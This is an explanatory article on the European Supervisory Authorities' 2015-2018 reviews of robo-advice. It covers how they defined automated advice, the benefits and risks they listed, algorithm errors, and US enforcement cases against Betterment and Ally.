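# The European Supervisory Authorities' reports on robo-advice, 2015 to 2018

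## The three documents and what they count as automated advice

Robo-advice is financial advice that a consumer gets from a computer program rather than from a person. The consumer answers an online questionnaire about income, plans and attitude to losses, and the program returns a recommendation, such as a fund to buy, an insurance policy to take out or a sum to borrow. Between December 2015 and September 2018, the European Union's three financial supervisory bodies, known collectively as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), published a discussion paper and two reports on the practice. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banking, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers investments.

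The ESAs had found such tools in all three sectors. Investment tools were the most mature, but even there fully automated advice existed in only a few member states. Since no single authority covered all three sectors, they worked through their Joint Committee, a forum for cooperation that dates from 1 January 2011. On 4 December 2015, the committee published its *Discussion Paper on automation in financial advice* (2015), in which it set out possible benefits and risks and asked for comments. A report with the authorities' conclusions followed on 16 December 2016. The authorities later surveyed national supervisors for the *Joint Committee Report on the results of the monitoring exercise* (2018), published on 5 September 2018. In both reports they decided against new rules across the three sectors.

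The European Supervisory Authorities do this work under Article 9 of the regulations that founded them. According to the EBA's consultation page for the discussion paper, Article 9 requires each authority to monitor new and existing financial activities. It also provides for guidelines and recommendations, and for bringing national supervisors together to coordinate how they treat an innovation.

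The consultation had 24 questions and closed on 4 March 2016. The authorities received 68 responses, according to the 2018 report. The EBA's page lists 54, from banks, insurers, fund managers, trade unions, consumer groups and one private individual. Respondents could ask for confidentiality, which may explain part of the difference. The EBA posted the replies under a common title, *Response to Joint Committee Discussion Paper on automation in financial advice*, and several respondents used theirs to dispute what the authorities had counted as advice.

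### How a simple tool works

One of the Joint Committee's examples is a simple banking tool that suggests how much a consumer could borrow. The consumer answers questions on household size, income, debt and age. The program uses the answers to draw up a household budget, which the consumer can adjust for an expensive hobby or a lot of travel. It then applies rules written beforehand to suggest an amount. It suggests no loan if the answers to questions 2, 6 and 9 are yes, and a limited loan if the sum entered at question 5 lies between two set figures. A set of rules like this is a decision tree, in which each answer selects a branch and the last branch gives the recommendation.

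The result therefore depends on what the consumer enters and on the program's built-in logic. Consumers enter facts, such as age, job and number of children, and judgements, such as investment goals and tolerance for risk. Many investment tools also use risk profiling, which sorts clients by how much investment risk they can and want to bear. Clients with similar risk profiles and time horizons may then get the same recommendation, so the advice can be fairly coarse even after a long questionnaire. The program can also recommend only the products it considers, which may be just a handful of funds.

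### Three criteria, and whose idea of advice

The authorities counted a tool as automated financial advice if it met three criteria:

1. The consumer uses the tool directly, with no human involvement or very little.
2. An algorithm produces an output from personal information that the consumer supplies.
3. The output is financial advice, or the consumer could reasonably take it to be.

Most of the argument has been about what counts as advice. The Joint Committee used the word in its everyday sense, as "an opinion or recommendation as to the appropriate choice of action", and gave practical reasons for setting the legal meaning aside. A common definition across three bodies of law would have been hard to reach, and a broad reading would cover every variant that might need attention. The authorities also believed that consumers understand advice broadly and ignore sectoral definitions. They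 started with what they called a "blank sheet of paper" and did not map the subject against existing legislation.

This definition set the scope of the authorities' study. A firm's legal duties still depended on the definitions in each sector's law, whether or not its website met the three criteria.

### What the law called advice

Those definitions had a common core in the "personal recommendation", and they left a large gap in banking.

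| Products | EU law | What the personal recommendation must concern |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), now MiFID II | One or more transactions in financial instruments |
| Insurance | Insurance Distribution Directive | One or more insurance contracts |
| Mortgages | Mortgage Credit Directive | One or more transactions relating to credit agreements, as an activity separate from granting or arranging the credit |
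| Other banking products, such as deposits and payment accounts | No common definition as of December 2015 | – |

A firm that gives investment advice must carry out a suitability assessment, which checks that its recommendations fit the client's knowledge, finances and aims, but a firm that only passes on information does not have to. The differences between sectors also troubled the industry, and the ESAs' 2016 report named them as one of the main barriers to automated advice, according to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow in *Joint Committee of ESAs report on automation in financial advice* (2016).

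The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), ESMA's predecessor, had already set out five tests for investment advice in *Understanding the definition of advice under MiFID* (2010). A service must pass all five to count as investment advice rather than information. It must include a recommendation, which requires an element of opinion and not just facts and figures. The recommendation must concern particular financial instruments, so a general preference for bonds over shares does not qualify. The firm must either present it as suitable for the client or base it on the client's circumstances. The firm must not issue it exclusively through distribution channels or to the public. The recipient must be an investor, a potential investor or an agent for either.

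CESR based the test about suitability and circumstances on how a reasonable observer would view the recommendation. The test is met if such an observer would think that the firm had considered the client's circumstances or was presenting the product as suitable, whatever the firm intended. One client's own impression is not decisive, since clients sometimes misunderstand the service they are getting. CESR's 2009 consultation draft had instead based the test on what the client reasonably believes.

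In 2015 the Joint Committee quoted CESR's reasonable-observer test, but its own criterion returned to the consumer's point of view and was broader. Under CESR's test, the observer looks for a recommendation fitted to a person, and the other four tests still apply. Under the Joint Committee's criterion, it is enough that the consumer has reasonable grounds to think the program is pointing to the right choice.

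The securities test is still in use. In July 2023 ESMA replaced CESR's text with a *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), noting that the legal definition had stayed substantially the same. The briefing kept the reasonable observer standard and made explicit that "advisor" includes an automated or semi-automated system that clients use themselves. A disclaimer that no advice is being given does not change whether the service counts as advice. A recommendation can also be implicit, as when a screen shows several products and highlights one with the remark that people like the client tend to buy it, an example ESMA gives.

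### Hard cases

Online motor insurance shows how broad the everyday meaning of advice is. The buyer enters an age, a car registration, a licence type and a no-claims discount, and gets initial quotes for different levels of cover. After more questions, on subjects such as driving history and employment, the program presents one or more policies that match the buyer's needs, and the buyer can complete the purchase without speaking to anyone. The Joint Committee counted this as automated advice. The Society of Pension Professionals, a British body, saw it as an execution-only sale, in which the firm carries out the customer's order without recommending anything, and thought the consumer decides essentially on price. The process looks much more like a recommendation if the last screen offers a single policy as the match for this driver than if it lists all the policies by premium and leaves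 the choice to the buyer.

The broad reading of advice also covered the budget tool that suggests a loan amount. Suggesting an amount arguably stops short of recommending a particular credit agreement, and outside mortgages the EU had no common definition of advice, so a study limited to advice as defined in law could have missed the tool.

Software that only a human adviser uses did not count as automated advice. A bank employee might run a customer's answers through the same algorithm and read out the result, but the customer never uses the program directly. The authorities also excluded online banking, advertisements, market data and tools that only provide information. They left out financial education sites and anything built by public authorities or consumer associations. That last exclusion depends on who runs the tool, since a public body's questionnaire could work exactly like a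 bank's.

Comparison websites were the hardest to classify. The Joint Committee put "most" of them out of scope, but a few pages later it named some of them among the tools whose output consumers may mistake for tailored advice. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) pointed out the inconsistency and asked which position was correct. The two passages are compatible if the classification depends on how a given site works, which is roughly what the authorities wrote, but they gave site operators no way to tell whether their own sites were in scope. CESR had offered a more helpful test, in which the critical factor was whether the process merely helps people choose by features that they themselves regard as important. If so, a personal recommendation is unlikely.

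In 2010 CESR described a comparison site that does not give advice as one that lists investment products for which the user is eligible, or that meet criteria the user has chosen. In 2023 ESMA dropped the words about eligibility and added that whether a site gives advice may depend on the type of information it collects. The ABI had defended comparison sites on the grounds that they collect information to establish eligibility and then present options. For investments, at least, the guidance now supports that defence less than it did in 2016.

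The European Banking Federation (EBF) raised a case that the authorities had not listed, in which a consumer applies for a loan online and a scoring program approves or rejects the application. The EBF thought this could be indirect automated advice on whether the applicant can afford the loan. The consumer uses the program directly and supplies personal information, so the only doubt is whether the output counts as advice. Arguably, the lender is only deciding whether to risk its own money, and the Mortgage Credit Directive separates advice from the granting of credit. But an applicant could reasonably take approval as confirmation that the loan is affordable. The authorities' criteria do not clearly exclude the case, and the EBF used it to argue for more precise definitions.

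### The quarrel over the consumer's meaning

British and industry respondents mostly wanted the authorities to start from the law. The ABI argued that a test based on consumers' perceptions would vary from one person to another and would not be legally sound. The test would also hold websites to a standard that nobody applied to telephone calls or conversations in a branch. On this view, quote generators and comparison sites guide or inform people who then buy for themselves. The ABI expected firms to withdraw such tools from the British market if regulators treated them as advice. The European Fund and Asset Management Association (EFAMA) complained that the paper "blurs" the legal definitions with the public's idea of advice, and the EBF feared that identical processes could have different legal consequences.

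The authorities asked what a consumer could *reasonably* perceive, which weakens the complaint about variation, since CESR had already shown that such a standard need not depend on each client's impressions. The warning about withdrawn tools concerned a step that the authorities had not proposed. Still, firms had some reason to worry about how a supervisor's choice of words might later affect them. The Society of Pension Professionals described the risk that someone would later deem a firm's guidance to be advice, and thought that the broad scope increased that risk.

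The reply from the consumer side was that people do not notice the distinction between advice and information. David Severn, a senior British financial regulator until 2004, wrote that in all the research he had seen in that job, consumers perceived anything that guided them to a particular outcome as advice, whatever the firm called it. They regarded only "unvarnished facts" as information. Severn cited no particular studies, but the ABI, which was on the other side of the argument, provided some support. Research it had commissioned in 2015 from the behavioural consultancy Ideas42 suggested that many consumers use "advice" for anything from a regulated adviser's recommendation to a post on an online forum. The ABI concluded that the confusion is not specific to automated tools. That is fair, but it also means that the authorities had described consumers correctly.

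Britain's Financial Services Consumer Panel took a position between the two. It agreed that consumers use the common meaning, and wrote that sites which merely transact sales can "masquerade" as advisers while bearing no liability for the customer's decisions. But it wanted to keep the legal boundary sharp and make it visible through a clear warning wherever a service falls outside regulated advice. One of its examples was Moneyfarm, an online investment firm that promised "totally unbiased" advice on its British homepage but said in its FAQ that it gave no investment advice, because it was a discretionary investment manager.

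Moneyfarm's explanation points to a gap in the 2015 scope, which did not cover portfolio management. Under portfolio management, the client gives the firm a mandate to invest at its own discretion, so the service need not legally involve a recommendation. Portfolio management and advice can still look much alike to the customer. EFAMA described some tools that steer users into a portfolio run at the firm's discretion, and others that steer them to a model portfolio and frame it as advice. The European authorities added a separate part on portfolio management when they surveyed national authorities in March 2018.

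They also loosened the requirement of little or no human help. Several respondents had objected in 2016 that most services would mix software with people, and a slide summary of the 2016 report on EIOPA's website, *ESAs report on automation in financial advice*, lists the greater frequency of hybrid models as one of seven conclusions. The 2018 survey expressly included hybrid models, in which customers use an automated tool and also get some human advice. A firm whose customers regularly spoke to an adviser might not have met the 2015 criteria but could have counted in 2018, so any comparison of the market between those dates is loose.

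## Expected benefits and the risks of losing the human adviser

The 2015 discussion paper listed 11 possible benefits, seven for consumers (B1 to B7) and four for firms (B8 to B11). It stated that all of them depended on the tools being technologically robust and doing what firms had designed them to do. Most of the benefits come in pairs, because the same feature of the software helps both the client and the firm.

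| Feature of the software | Benefit to consumers | Benefit to firms |
|---|---|---|
| Serving one more client costs little | B1: cheaper advice | B8: lower cost of giving advice |
| Anyone can use it online at any hour | B2: advice for more kinds of people; B3: more providers to choose from, including foreign ones; B4: faster and easier advice | B9: more potential clients |
| The same rules apply to every client | B5: more consistent advice | B10: a consistent service |
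| It processes new data quickly | B6: advice based on current market information | Also part of B10 |
| It records each step | B7: a record of the advice | B11: easier auditing |

### The benefits and the objections to them

A firm has to pay to build the tool, but each additional client costs little, so the firm can afford to serve people with small sums to invest. Markit, a company that built investment websites for banks and wealth managers, argued that firms could cheaply offer poorer clients a service designed for rich ones. But lower costs do not guarantee lower prices, since a firm that faces little competition can keep the savings. The Association of Investment Companies (AIC), a British trade body, warned that firms might gain at consumers' expense if tools steered people to whatever suited the firm. FPSB Europe, a network of bodies that certify financial planners, expected some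 of the costs to return, because firms would have to maintain a larger client base and some clients would want a human adviser once they had more money.

The authorities hoped robo-advice would reach people who had never consulted an adviser, such as the young and those who felt they were not wealthy enough. But a respondent from the British pensions field pointed out that people who are uncomfortable online or have limited internet access would benefit less. In the 2018 report, some national authorities named poor digital and financial literacy as a barrier, since consumers who lack these skills prefer to deal with someone face to face. The AIC mentioned language and differences in complaint and compensation schemes as obstacles to using foreign providers.

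The argument for consistency was that a well-developed algorithm may be more accurate than a person at complex, repetitive tasks, and that it gives clients with similar characteristics similar advice wherever they live. Another respondent replied that this helps only if the firm has calibrated the algorithm correctly, and called for thorough back-testing on past data. FPSB Europe questioned the aim itself, because people who give similar answers to a questionnaire may need different advice. Its examples were a couple whose child needs long-term care, a client who has US tax obligations because their second nationality is American, and a woman willing to earn less so that she can write a book. FPSB Europe speaks for a profession that competes with these tools, but its examples are fair. Asking more questions would catch some of these cases but reduce the speed promised in B4.

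The record of the advice process is probably the least disputed benefit. The client can print the questions and answers that led to a recommendation, and the firm's compliance staff can trace how it was reached. But even a complete record does not show whether the client understood the questions.

### Misread questions and out-of-date answers

Nine of the 16 risks in the 2015 discussion paper concern what changes when a program takes over the adviser's conversation with the client. The authorities acknowledged that many of these risks also exist with human advisers, but included them where automation could make the harm more likely or more serious.

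One risk is that consumers do not understand what information the tool needs or how it uses their answers (R2). For example, a consumer asked for net yearly income may enter the gross figure. In a tool that suggests a loan amount, this mistake would overstate the household budget and probably make the suggested loan too large. A bank employee who could see the consumer's payslip would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. Other questions use technical terms that consumers do not know, or rely entirely on consumers' own assessment of their risk profile.

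Correct answers can also lead to unsuitable advice. A tool that considers only retirement savings will ignore the cost of a child's studies. Advice can also become outdated. A consumer who loses a job and then follows last year's recommendation is relying on answers that are no longer true. Continuous market data does not solve this problem, because the client still has to come back and enter the change. Markit observed that most of the tools in the discussion paper were "point in time" tools, and suggested that tools could instead follow clients over time and prompt them to act.

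Consumers may also misunderstand the advice itself (R1). They have no one to ask when they read about fees, fixed terms and how to end the contract, and they may dismiss warnings as "legal small print". FPSB Europe thought that making clients tick a box to confirm they understand might protect the seller but not the client. In 2018, the Joint Committee reported that firms still found it hard to profile clients correctly without meeting them.

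Clients can also give false answers on purpose. FPSB Europe warned that someone who already wanted a particular product could adjust the answers until the tool recommended it. Clients often don't need to do this, because they can change the recommendation directly. *Robo-Advisors* (2023), the seventh yearly report by the European investors' association Better Finance, found that most platforms let clients adjust the recommended allocation before committing any money, even until the forecast return matched what they had hoped for.

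### "Free" advice and personal data

Advice that appears to be free may have a hidden cost (R3). A firm can charge nothing for a recommendation and make up the income through higher fees on the product, or it can design the tool to steer clients to its own products. FPSB Europe's Irish member had seen tools that tended to encourage clients to replace outside investments with in-house ones, and that might not take full account of the fees and tax losses from switching.

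Having a human adviser does not make conflicts of interest obvious. Better Finance cites research on Italian households in which 37% of respondents believed that advice was free and another 45% did not know whether the adviser received any payment. Better Finance found no public evidence that the robo-advisers it reviewed kept commissions for recommending products, although one of the 11 EU platforms disclosed nothing about commissions. In its *Robo Advice Report 2020* (2021), two of 12 platforms did not adequately disclose whether their advice was independent. But Better Finance selected platforms without ties to large financial groups, so its results provide little evidence about tools run by banks that sell their own products.

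The *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), a review of 16 US services by the investment research firm Morningstar, gives a current example. Ally Invest places clients by default in a portfolio that has no advisory fee but keeps 30% of their money in cash. Its alternative holds 2% in cash and charges 0.30% a year. Morningstar expects the large cash holding to reduce long-term returns, so over time the free version could easily cost a client more than the fee.

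Consumers may also overestimate how far a tool has tailored its output to them (R4). Answering a series of personal questions raises their expectations, even if the program only compares prices. They may then buy the cheapest product without noticing, for instance, that it has a fixed term.

Firms may use consumers' answers for profiling or sell them to third parties (R6). Consumers may consent without understanding this, because websites encourage them to accept the terms quickly. The authorities also worried that people who get used to typing financial details into websites would be easier targets for phishing. Platforms have since asked for more data earlier. Better Finance dropped two platforms from its 2022 sample because they had begun to require an identified account before showing any advice.

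### Speed, follow-through and access to a person

Ease of use can lead consumers to rush through the questions and make a decision without considering the risks (R10). FPSB Europe feared that easy access would tempt people to jump in and out of the market instead of keeping to a long-term plan. A respondent from the securities sector doubted that regulated advice could be so quick, since clients sometimes have conflicting aims that the firm must discuss with them before offering a solution.

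The authorities also feared the opposite, that a consumer would receive advice and do nothing (R11). This is more likely if the tool stops at the recommendation and leaves the consumer to find the product. A purchase button on the last screen would reduce this risk, but it would also make it easier to act on a hasty decision. The discussion paper listed the two risks separately and did not discuss the trade-off.

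If automated advice became widespread, demand for human advisers could fall and firms might stop offering them (R13). That would hurt people who lack internet access or prefer to talk to someone. The authorities also saw a risk that, where firms kept their advisers, clients would rely on them and disregard the tool (R15). The securities respondent did not consider this a risk, because customers would always want the choice. It is still a concern for a firm's budget, since the savings in B8 depend on clients not calling an adviser.

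In the United States, human advice remains available as an addition to the software. Morningstar found only one remaining robo-adviser that offered no contact with a person. But access often depends on wealth. Betterment charges 0.25% a year for its automated service and 0.65% for a version with human planners, which requires at least $100,000. SoFi gives all its customers access to a planner.

Human contact does not guarantee good advice. French supervisors told the Joint Committee that they had seen most mis-selling in channels that combined the internet with the telephone. They had also found very little fully automated advice, so their observation does not show that full automation was safer.

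### Testing cost and consistency

The ESAs concluded in 2016 that they had described the benefits accurately, but that these might not yet be fully realised or might need caveats, because automated advice was at such an early stage. According to the 2018 report, national authorities had largely confirmed the list of benefits. They had little data to go on, since very few knew how many clients used automated advice or what kind of people they were, so they could hardly tell whether it was reaching the young and the less wealthy.

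Since 2018, Better Finance's researchers have tested the tools more directly by posing as the same two clients on each platform and comparing the recommendations. The "millennial" is 30, has €10,000, wants to buy a property in five years and is willing to take large risks. The "baby boomer" is 50, has €100,000, is saving for retirement over 20 years and is more cautious.

The early results were mixed. Better Finance's *Robo Advice Report 2018* (2018) judged the recommendations sufficiently personalised, but it also found obscured fees and "inexplicable" differences between portfolios, according to Grahame-Clarke (2018), in *Massive differences uncovered by robo adviser secret shoppers*. In the 2022 exercise, which covered 16 platforms in Europe, the United States, Australia and Singapore, the differences were still large:

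| Result in 2022 | Millennial | Baby boomer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio in equities, all 16 platforms | 23–100% | 0–95% |
| Share of portfolio in equities, 11 EU platforms | 23–63% | 22–95% |
| Forecast annual return | 1.90–7.28% | 1.47–7.12% |
| Platforms within the reference range for equities | 5 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The reference ranges were 60–100% for the millennial and 35–75% for the baby boomer. They came from a model questionnaire by academics, and Better Finance did not treat them as a measure of good advice.

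Some disagreement was to be expected, because each client's time horizon and appetite for risk suggested opposite allocations. Nine platforms gave the millennial more equities, five gave the baby boomer more, and two gave both clients the same share. The platforms evidently differed in which factor they gave more weight, as human advisers might. Better Finance noted that traditional advisers also differ in their allocations, but its test did not include any.

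The forecasts are harder to defend. One platform put none of the baby boomer's money in equities and projected a return of 5.08% a year, while another put in 95% and projected 5.51%. Differences between countries may explain part of this, but a single platform's projection for the baby boomer also rose from 2.04% in 2021 to 7.12% in 2022.

These results undermine the hope that good advice would no longer depend on finding the right adviser, because it still depends on which website the client chooses. They do not refute the narrower claim in B5, that one algorithm treats similar clients alike. Recommendations also varied widely in the United States. Better Finance cites a March 2016 report by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, in which seven digital advisers recommended between 51% and 90% in equities for the same 27-year-old.

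The evidence on cost is more favourable. In 2022 the European platforms charged between 0.48% and 1.65% a year, which Better Finance considered much lower than traditional distributors' fees. In the United States, the median advisory fee was 0.30% in 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Morningstar ranks best and worst robo-advisers* (2022). Morningstar put it at 0.25% in its January 2025 report, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser.

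Clients have therefore received at least part of the saving, but prices are no longer clearly falling. The US median fee was the same as in Morningstar's 2023 study, most services had held or raised their fees, and the highest fee had risen from 0.89% to 1.87%. Flat charges are a particular problem for the small savers the authorities hoped to reach. Acorns' cheapest plan costs $3 a month, which is 0.24% a year on $15,000 but 2.53% on its estimated average account of $1,425. Fidelity Go charges nothing on accounts up to $25,000.

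Morningstar also found no consensus on what to ask clients or how to build their portfolios. Some questionnaires had a handful of questions and others more than a dozen. Fidelity Go used six stock and bond funds and a little cash, while Schwab used more than 50 funds. Most services rebalance automatically when markets move a portfolio away from its target, which provides part of the benefit expected in B6. But the target typically stays fixed until the client chooses another portfolio or retakes the questionnaire, and only some services prompt clients to do so every year. Morningstar compared the services' methods rather than sending one client through all 16, so its findings help explain why recommendations differ but do not measure by how much.

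## Errors in the algorithm and how they spread

A robo-advice tool can give advice that its own designers would consider wrong. In 2015 the Joint Committee of the ESAs named three causes: built-in assumptions that do not fit the client (R7), mistakes made in development (R8) and manipulation by an attacker (R9). Different recommendations for the same client do not show that a tool is faulty, because two sound tools can recommend different portfolios.

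### Assumptions, mistakes and tampering

A tool can work as designed and still give poor advice if it relies on an unsuitable assumption. The authorities gave the example of a program that assumes interest rates will stay low. Such a program might suggest a variable-rate mortgage of €200,000 over 25 years, which costs about €848 a month at 2% but €1,169 at 5%. A household that could only just afford the lower payment would be in trouble once rates rose, even if it had answered every question correctly. Tools that fit all clients into a few preset options have a similar weakness. Britain's Financial Services Consumer Panel saw such design limits as a trade-off for cheaper advice, and warned that they could lead to mis-selling, the sale of products that do not suit the buyer.

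Mistakes in development are more likely when the algorithm is complex or when programmers build it without financial advisers. A programmer can confirm that the code follows the specification without noticing that the specification would put a retired client in a risky fund. Development mistakes and bad assumptions can overlap, since someone who knows little about mortgages is also more likely to choose a bad assumption about them.

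A firm's compliance, risk and audit staff should catch errors that the developers miss, but the authorities thought these staff might not be used to examining algorithms. Someone who is good at reviewing client files may not know which cases to use to test a decision tree.

The same inexperience would give an attacker more time before being detected. If someone hacked the tool and changed its logic, no human adviser would be there to notice odd recommendations. Tests before launch would not catch the change, because it would come later, so the firm would have to keep comparing the program it is running with the version it approved.

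### An illustration: one wrong cut-off

In this example with invented figures, a questionnaire gives each client a score. Clients with fewer than 13 points should get a "cautious" portfolio with 20% in shares, and clients with 13 or more should get a "balanced" one with 60%. A programmer enters 11 as the threshold instead of 13, so a client who has €10,000 and scores 12 gets the balanced portfolio. Shares then fall by 30%, while the rest of the portfolio holds its value.

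| Client scoring 12 | Correct cut-off (13) | Wrong cut-off (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | Cautious | Balanced |
| Amount in shares | €2,000 | €6,000 |
| Loss when shares fall 30% | €600 | €1,800 |
| Portfolio after the fall | €9,400 | €8,200 |

The mistake costs this client €1,200. It affects everyone who scores 11 or 12 and nobody else. If the firm has 10,000 clients with €10,000 each, and 800 of them have one of those scores, the extra losses come to €960,000. If 100 human advisers shared the same clients equally and one misremembered the cut-off, about eight clients would lose an extra €9,600 between them.

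The fault is hard to notice while markets are rising. If shares gained 30%, the misclassified client would make €1,800 instead of €600 and would have little reason to complain. All 800 clients would discover the problem in the same downturn, and the firm would face their claims at the same time.

### Severn's comparison and the reply about auditing

David Severn, a former British regulator, argued in his reply to the consultation that a flawed program automatically puts all of a firm's customers at risk, whereas a less competent human adviser endangers only their own clients. His worst case was a system that recommends the same product whatever the consumer enters, which he called an "automatic mis-selling machine". Severn was not opposed to software, and while at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, he had commissioned a program to test a simplified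 form of advice for people with fairly straightforward needs.

The FSA's head of investments policy, Peter Smith, had already given a similar warning, according to Sinclair in *Simplified advice*. He said that a mistake built into an automated service could go undetected and spread to many clients.

Most faults do not affect every customer. In the illustration, 9,200 of the 10,000 clients still get the right portfolio. A fault exposes everyone only if it lies on a path that all clients take, as it does in Severn's machine. Firms with human advisers can make central mistakes too. Nazir reports in *2Plan sets aside more than £1m for redress* that 2plan Wealth Management, a British advice firm, set aside £501,575 in its 2024 accounts because it had failed to apply its own asset allocation correctly on one investment platform. The contrast is therefore between errors made centrally and errors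 made by one adviser, and with automation more decisions are made centrally.

Severn had urged the FSA and its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to consider accrediting software for advice and risk profiling. An accreditor could quickly expose a mis-selling machine by entering different invented clients and checking whether the recommendation ever changed. A wrong cut-off would be harder to find, because the accreditor would need to test scores close to the boundary and know which cut-off the firm had intended. The firm could also change the setting after approval. The ESAs did not adopt the proposal, although ESMA's 2018 guidelines cover how firms should test their algorithms.

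The main reply to Severn is that a logged, repeatable process is easier to audit than a conversation. In the illustration, a reviewer could run scores of 10 to 13 through the tool and find the error in minutes. The firm could then search its records for everyone who had scored 11 or 12 and correct all 800 cases. To find the eight clients of the forgetful adviser, the firm might have to read that adviser's files one by one.

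But a reviewer cannot spot the error from the log alone. The log shows the program applying a cut-off of 11 consistently, which looks correct unless the reviewer knows that the cut-off should be 13. The authorities also wanted firms to keep enough information to show that the advice was suitable when they gave it, including the client's answers, the state of the market and the products then available.

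This reply is also more convincing for decision trees than for programs that learn their own rules from data, which may have no written cut-off to check. In 2016 Severn knew of no advice system that deserved to be called artificial intelligence, but he expected one before long. In 2018 national authorities reported that some firms were developing self-learning advice.

### Faults that supervisors have found

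The Joint Committee's 2018 report described one concrete failure. During its supervisory work, a national authority had found that a poorly designed and implemented risk-profiling algorithm misclassified clients, giving them an excessively high risk profile, as in the illustration. The service was partly automated portfolio management rather than advice. The report did not name the authority or say how many clients were affected or how much they lost, so the case shows that such faults occurred but not how much harm they did. It is also hard to reconcile with the authorities' statement that the risks had not materialised.

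According to *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, faults and undisclosed limits in an automated service run by the American robo-adviser Betterment cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The service sold funds that had fallen in value, so that clients could use the losses to reduce their tax, and replaced them with similar funds. Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay a $9 million penalty.

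| Problem at Betterment | Clients or accounts that lost | Potential tax benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned accounts every other day while advertising daily scans | About 25,000 | $1.9 million |
| Did not disclose limits on the service for clients with more than one portfolio strategy | At least 3,200 | $1 million |
| Two coding errors switched the service off for clients who had chosen it | At least 700 | $1.1 million |

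The coding errors affected the fewest clients but cost them the most, roughly $1,600 per account compared with about $76 for the reduced scanning. One error affected more than 600 joint trust accounts for over two and a half years. The other lasted nearly three years and arose because two client databases did not exchange data properly for certain accounts. Severn had complained that the 2015 discussion paper ignored problems with poorly matched computer systems, though he meant systems that firms had inherited through mergers.

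Betterment discovered one error because a client asked a question, and the other because an investment adviser who used its platform asked one. It fixed the first error but told none of the other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that they had lost nothing. This is a serious problem for the argument about auditing, since making a process easy to check only helps if someone checks it.

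For a period of about a year and a half, Betterment also could not produce accurate records of which clients had switched the tax service on. The order supports the authorities' concern about control staff. Until April 2021, Betterment had no adequate procedures to ensure that its engineers talked to the compliance staff who reviewed its statements to clients. The SEC partly blamed this for the inaccurate descriptions of the service, but did not say that it had caused the coding errors.

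More recent American cases concern records and disclosure. In October 2025 Ally Invest agreed to pay $850,000 after technical errors caused it to fail to preserve more than 22 million business communications over six years, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA fines Ally Invest $850k over recordkeeping failures* (2025). The case shows that a digital business does not automatically keep complete records, though these communications may not have been records of automated advice.

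Ally's portfolio with 30% in cash also led to a penalty, of $500,000. The SEC found that Ally had chosen the percentage partly to replace the income it lost by charging no advisory fee, and had not properly told clients about this conflict of interest (*In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc*, 2026). Ally had also said that it managed the portfolios according to Modern Portfolio Theory, a method of balancing risk and return, when it applied the theory only to the other 70%. From September 2019 to September 2022, Ally recommended this account to new robo-advice clients by default. This case is therefore the closest of these to Severn's machine, although clients could choose another account and the SEC objected to the disclosures rather than to the portfolio itself. Testing for bugs would not have found the problem, because the software worked as Ally intended.

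### When many tools act alike

Widespread use of these tools could cause losses even if every tool worked correctly. The authorities feared that tools built on the same or similar technology would lead many consumers to make the same trades at the same time (R12). Suppose that several tools advise clients to sell shares after a 10% fall, which might be reasonable advice if only one client followed it. The sales push prices down further, which leads other tools to recommend selling too, and clients who sell late get much less than the advice assumed.

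Whether this happens depends on the rule that the tools share. Many robo-advisers rebalance towards a fixed target, so they buy shares when share prices fall. In the illustration, the balanced portfolio falls to €8,200, of which €4,200 is in shares. To return to 60% in shares, the program has to buy €720 of them. A large number of such tools would therefore support prices in a falling market.

Better Finance's test clients received widely differing portfolios, which suggests that the tools are not very similar. But tools with different targets can react to a shock in the same way, and different brands may use the same software. National authorities reported in 2018 that established financial firms were increasingly forming partnerships with technology firms, and that the market seemed fairly concentrated, though they had limited data. The market was small, so a large effect on prices was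 unlikely at the time. If a few suppliers came to dominate it, a coding error at one of them could reach the clients of several firms. Accreditation might add to this risk if firms all bought the same approved program.

### Who answers for a fault

When several firms supply parts of a service, the client may not know which of them is giving the advice (R5). One company's tool might collect the answers and another's might produce the recommendation. The client then has to work out where to complain, which may depend on whether the program malfunctioned or the advice was unsuitable. This is harder when a provider is in another country, because the client is less likely to know how to seek compensation there.

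The firms may not agree among themselves either (R16). Suppose a bank offers the questionnaire from the illustration under its own name, but a technology company built it. If the bank specified a cut-off of 13 and the company entered 11, the bank has a good argument for recovering its costs from the company. If the bank specified 11, the company did what the bank had asked. Without a clear contract, they could argue about this for a long time while the client waits. The authorities warned that banks with weak controls over their suppliers might inappropriately pass on responsibilities that the banks themselves owed to clients.

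The firm that deals with the client also has the most to lose from a fault (R14). It may have to compensate many people at once, and the damage to its reputation can spread to its other services. Dew (2025) raises the same concern about Australia in *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?*, saying that licensed firms that use these tools must still meet an adviser's obligations and could face a class action if clients lose money.

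A firm may be unable to pay a client's valid claim. Severn warned that claims over a badly designed system could put a firm out of business and leave better-run firms to fund the compensation. In 2018 one national authority reported that some robo-advisers were losing money, and feared that they would turn to more aggressive marketing. Those firms would then have had more clients and less money to compensate them if the algorithm was wrong.

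## The case for writing no new rules

The ESAs postponed new rules on robo-advice rather than ruling them out. In December 2016 they decided "for the time being" not to develop additional requirements across banking, insurance and investments, according to Regulation Tomorrow. In September 2018 they concluded that no immediate action was necessary. They would survey the market again only if its development and risks warranted it.

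According to EIOPA's slide summary, the 2016 report's seven conclusions covered the benefits, the risks, the laws that already applied, examples of automated advice, future monitoring, hybrid models and the definition of advice. The authorities said they left the rules alone because several EU directives already covered automated advice, and because some of the risks were unlikely to cause widespread harm at such an early stage. In 2018 they added that the risks had not materialised.

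Investment Executive reported at the time that the authorities also committed to follow the market, examine whether firms complied with existing law and assess the effects across borders.

### Did existing law cover the risks?

When the Joint Committee of the ESAs listed the 16 risks in 2015, it deliberately did not take existing law into account. It named directives that might apply, on subjects from distance marketing to data protection, and wrote that such laws "might, to an extent, mitigate some of the risks". It also described the legal framework as unclear and its treatment of the three sectors as inconsistent.

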